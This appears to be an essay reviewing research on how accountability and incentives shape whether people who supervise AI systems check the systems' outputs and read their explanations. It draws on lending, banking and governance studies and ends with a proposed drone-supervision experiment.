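People may check an AI's work less when they are less responsible for it. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. When an AI was described as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors, and individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points. But the label may also have made the AI seem more competent, and people check a competent colleague less.

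### Checking is not the same as reading explanations

These experiments measured verification or errors, not whether people read an agent's explanation. The students in the flight simulation could compare the aid with a gauge, and the recruiters could compare the dashboard with the applicant's details. But an explanation comes from the agent or from a tool added to it, so it may contain the same mistake as the decision.

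Accountability could make a supervisor more careful but less interested in explanations. If a drone proposes landing on a riverbank, a careful supervisor with seven seconds left may do better to study the video than to read the drone's explanation for choosing it. The professionals in van der Waa and colleagues' triage simulation likewise felt responsible for their patients but hardly used the explanations.

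In other cases, such as Herbert's rejection of April, only the explanation could reveal the mistake. Wanting to check should then lead people to read explanations more, provided they suspect a mistake. The experiments on automation bias make this a reasonable guess, but they do not test it.

Reading explanations more does not necessarily reduce errors. In Matschak and colleagues' used-car experiment, people who found the AI more transparent tended to take more of its wrong advice. A supervisor who reads an explanation because a board might ask about it could likewise become more confident in a bad landing.

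### The people who have to explain a decision

Many people answer for automated decisions they cannot change. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems they used every day, meeting each at their workplace for about an hour and a half. Six were doctors, five worked in banks and five worked in or around management, including two crew members at a chain whose software scheduled their shifts.

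The doctors made the final decision themselves and wanted help checking the AI's suggestion against their own judgment. A radiologist wanted the software to warn him when poor scan quality might limit its performance, or when a scan did not resemble its training data. Several participants wanted to know which alternatives the system had considered. Experts preferred short signals, while less experienced workers needed fuller reasons they could learn from.

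The bankers were in a different position because software approved or refused the loans, but the bankers told customers the result. One banker said of refused applicants, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved for a loan and the other refused. He could only tell the refused friend that he didn't know why.

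Lee and colleagues use the term "explainer-of-record" for the person through whom an institution answers for a decision its software made. The bankers in this role wanted explanations they could pass on, including what had counted against the customer and what would change the result. One asked, "Which levers do I need to pull?" Two branch managers also described bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters. They thought the software had not accounted for these circumstances, but they had few ways to record them or change the decision.

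A good explanation would help these bankers answer their customers, but it would not let them reverse a bad refusal. Lee and colleagues describe the problem as an asymmetry between accountability and authority, because the worker is still accountable but the authority has moved to the AI.

### What people want from an agent they oversee

People who oversee all of a company's agents want different information. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists and surveyed 370 executives. The specialists worried more about what the agents were doing than about how a model weighs its inputs. Some companies had thousands of agents, many built by employees without technical training, and nobody could say who owned each one.

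They therefore wanted a register of agents and their owners, a list of what each agent could access and a map of its connections to other agents. They also wanted a record of the steps behind each decision and a way to stop an agent that drifted from its goal. "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" one of them asked. In the survey, 76% of executives rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical, and 80% gave the same rating to automated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a rule.

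Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in this demand. The survey also measures what executives call important, not what they read. Still, it makes sense that people accountable for many agents ask first for ownership and records, since they cannot read the reasons for every decision.

| Person | What they need to find out | Information that helps |
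|---|---|---|
| Supervisor deciding whether to intervene | Is this decision wrong, and can I still stop it? | Reasons to doubt this output, and the alternatives |
| Banker who must explain a refusal | What can I truthfully tell this customer? | What counted against them, and what would change the result |
| Worker whose shifts an AI assigns | Does the system treat me fairly over time? | The rules for assigning work, and patterns over many weeks |
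| Specialist overseeing many agents | Who owns this agent, and what did it do? | A register, a list of permissions and a trace of steps |

The same person can need several of these at different times. If a company designs the "Explain" button to answer the cyclist's or the board's questions, the button may give a thorough account that is useless to someone who has only seven seconds.

### When overruling the machine needs defending

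The interviews show that accountability shapes what people want from an explanation, but not that people use explanations to protect themselves. The bankers mostly wanted to help their customers. The closest example of defensive use in Lee and colleagues' interviews comes from the workers in management, where a recruiting director said that his colleagues usually followed the AI's recommendation and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

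In that workplace, accountability pushes people towards agreeing with the AI. A recruiter has to justify departing from its ranking, but nobody will ask why they followed it. If the AI's explanation makes the ranking look sensible, departing from it becomes even harder to justify. Radiologists have a similar reason to agree with an AI's alarm, since Bernstein and colleagues' mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly when they overruled a correct one.

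Older research supports the idea that accountable people may choose what will please their audience. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that would be acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, raise the same concern about managers who take advice from algorithms and try to anticipate what a third party would prefer.

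Wilkins cites a review of earlier experiments, which found that accountability usually helped most when people knew about it before they decided and did not know what their audience thought. A company's board could therefore tell supervisors at the start of a shift that it will review some of their decisions, without hinting that it prefers them to trust the drone. It could also review decisions to agree with the drone as often as decisions to overrule it, because otherwise supervisors will soon learn which choice is safer for them.

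### Real loans and an explanation people could decline

The best evidence that people avoid explanations comes from a lending experiment in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026). Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and their decisions could affect real $10,000 loans. The lender's AI had predicted which of two borrowers was more likely to default. Both borrowers were unemployed and the loans were interest-free, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

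The experiment went roughly as follows:

1. **Chan set the participants' pay at random.** Some got a fixed bonus of $0.50. The others got $1.00, but only if the loan was repaid, so their interests matched the lender's.
2. **Many participants chose what to see.** They could ask for the AI's prediction, an explanation of it, or both. Some learned beforehand that the explanation might involve the borrowers' race and gender, while others learned that it might involve financial factors.
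3. **They decided about the loans.** The plan Chan registered before the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), describes a choice between approving only the borrower the AI favoured and approving both.
4. **They judged another participant.** They could reduce the bonus of somebody who had made a selfish decision. A reduction of $1.00 cost them one cent.

About 80% of participants asked for the prediction, but only about 45% of those who could see an explanation chose to. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the prediction and less likely to ask for the explanation. *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary by the research library Altiorem, reports that they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations. The Harvard institute reports a difference of about 10 points for people who had been prompted to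 think about fairness.

Participants had reason to expect the explanation to be unwelcome. Altiorem reports that when it revealed that the AI had counted a borrower's race and gender against them, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to split the money equally between the two borrowers. Altiorem also gives this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Most people who saw the explanation still did not split the money equally.

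Chan calls the avoidance wilful ignorance. A participant who knows that the AI penalises women must either give up some chance of the bonus or knowingly profit from discrimination. One who doesn't look can follow the AI and feel better about it. The gap between the two pay groups almost disappeared when Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details (the registered plan used odd or even telephone numbers), and it also faded when participants expected a purely financial explanation. These results count against the main alternatives, which are that people dislike reading or that those with a stake in repayment saw no use for the explanation. A general dislike of reading would not make the gap depend on what the explanation was about.

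### How others punished those who did not look

Altiorem reports that other participants penalized people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation, taking away 13.3% of their earnings. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the prediction.

Supervisors who leave an explanation unopened to protect themselves from blame may be taking a risk. Chan's participants seem to have regarded declining to look as a choice that deserved punishment in itself. Lima and colleagues found that observers did not blame a user more just because a system explained itself, but nobody in their stories had declined to look.

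The size of the penalties is hard to interpret because punishing cost almost nothing. A court or an employer would also ask whether the person had time to read the explanation and any reason to suspect a problem. Chan's loan officers could have looked at the explanation, but a drone supervisor with seven seconds may have had a good reason not to.

### People who had no wish to avoid anything

Some people may not open explanations because they don't see how the information would help. Chan's second experiment removed the conflict over fairness. The AI had labelled a real past loan as high risk, perhaps because the borrower had a two-year employment gap. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate, which made the gap much less worrying.

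The explanation was now worth more. If it showed that the gap was the reason for the label, participants could conclude that the AI had misjudged the borrower; otherwise, they still had reason to take the label seriously. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through this reasoning.

A drone supervisor who knows about the festival on the riverbank could make the same mistake. They may feel that they already know more than the drone and don't need its reasons, although their knowledge and the drone's reasons are most useful together. A few minutes of training on when to ask for an explanation may help this supervisor more than a warning about responsibility.

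### From loans to emergency landings

Chan varied people's financial interest in the outcome, not how accountable they were. Nobody told the participants that they would have to justify their decisions. Those whose bonus depended on repayment had something like a duty to the lender but none to the borrowers. The result is strong evidence that a conflict of interest can make people avoid explanations, but only indirect evidence about the effect of a review board.

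The conflict may also be smaller in safety work. A biased prediction could still earn the loan officer a bonus, while a supervisor rarely gains from a crash. Supervisors who would be blamed for an accident have a selfish reason to read an explanation that might help prevent it. The situation is closer to Chan's when the danger falls on outsiders and the supervisor has to give something up to avoid it. For example, a delivery supervisor loses an on-time bonus by diverting the drone, and a factory supervisor misses a target by stopping the line.

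An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives work. Suppose 10% of landing sites have a hidden hazard that the explanation would reveal, and one in ten landings on a hazardous site injures someone. Diverting the drone costs the supervisor $5. If someone is injured, the company fines the supervisor $20 if they did not know about the hazard and $100 if they did.

- **Leaving the explanation closed** costs 0.1 × 0.1 × $20 = $0.20 per landing on average.
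- **Reading it and diverting from hazards** costs 0.1 × $5 = $0.50.
- **Reading it and landing anyway** costs 0.1 × 0.1 × $100 = $1.00.

A selfish supervisor leaves the explanation closed. If the company instead fines supervisors $100 whether or not they read the explanation, leaving it closed costs them $1.00, and reading it becomes the better choice. The company could also stop charging supervisors for diverting, so that reading costs them nothing.

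Responsibility can therefore discourage people from reading explanations if ignorance is an excuse, and encourage them to read if it is not. But the higher fine is fair only if the supervisor has enough time to read the explanation and can act on it. Paying supervisors the same when they divert is safer, because it removes the temptation without blaming anyone.

Two other differences limit how far the loan experiment applies. Chan recruited participants online for one short task, whereas supervisors make the same kind of decision every day and may form habits. A workplace can also record who opened an explanation, which would make deliberate ignorance easier to detect and perhaps less common. But being recorded could lead people to open explanations without reading them.

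### An experiment on supervisors and explanations

No published experiment seems to have varied supervisors' responsibility for an agent and measured whether they asked for its explanations or how long they spent reading them. Chan recorded requests for explanations but varied pay instead of responsibility. Studies of automation bias did vary accountability, but they measured checking or errors. In 2019 Wilkins found only two earlier experiments on accountability in human-automation work, both about monitoring. *The extended hollowed mind* has since called for experiments that vary accountability and measure how long people spend verifying an AI's output and how often they correct planted errors.

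The drone simulation could be adapted to test the link directly:

1. **Vary responsibility at random.** Before the first flight, tell one group that a board will judge their results and another that it will judge how they decided. A third group hears nothing about a board. All three should get the same pay and the same warning that the drone makes mistakes, since Kupfer and colleagues found that such a warning has its own effect.
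2. **Put the explanation behind a button.** Participants enter a provisional choice and then confirm or change it. The software records whether they open the explanation before the provisional choice, after it or never, and how long they keep it open.
3. **Plant different mistakes.** The explanation reveals some of them and the video reveals others. This separates people who read more from people who look more carefully.
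4. **Vary what the knowledge would cost.** In some flights, the explanation might reveal a danger to bystanders, and avoiding it means losing a bonus. In others, avoiding the danger costs nothing.
5. **Vary the time.** Some emergencies allow seven seconds and others a minute, which shows whether people leave explanations closed because they are busy.

The three responses should then leave different traces:

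| Response | Opening the explanation | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | More often, mainly before choosing | More |
| Building a defence | More often, mainly after choosing and when the board will judge the method | About the same |
| Avoiding knowledge | Less often, mainly when the knowledge would cost a bonus | Fewer of those that only the explanation reveals |

If 45% of people normally open an explanation and responsibility raises this to 55%, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from one decision per person. Recording several decisions from each person would reduce that number, though not in proportion, because some people open every explanation and others open none.

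Students recruited online could provide these numbers, but the results for pilots are a reason to include professionals too. If experienced supervisors already feel responsible, telling them about a board may change little, and it would be more useful to compare boards that ask different questions.
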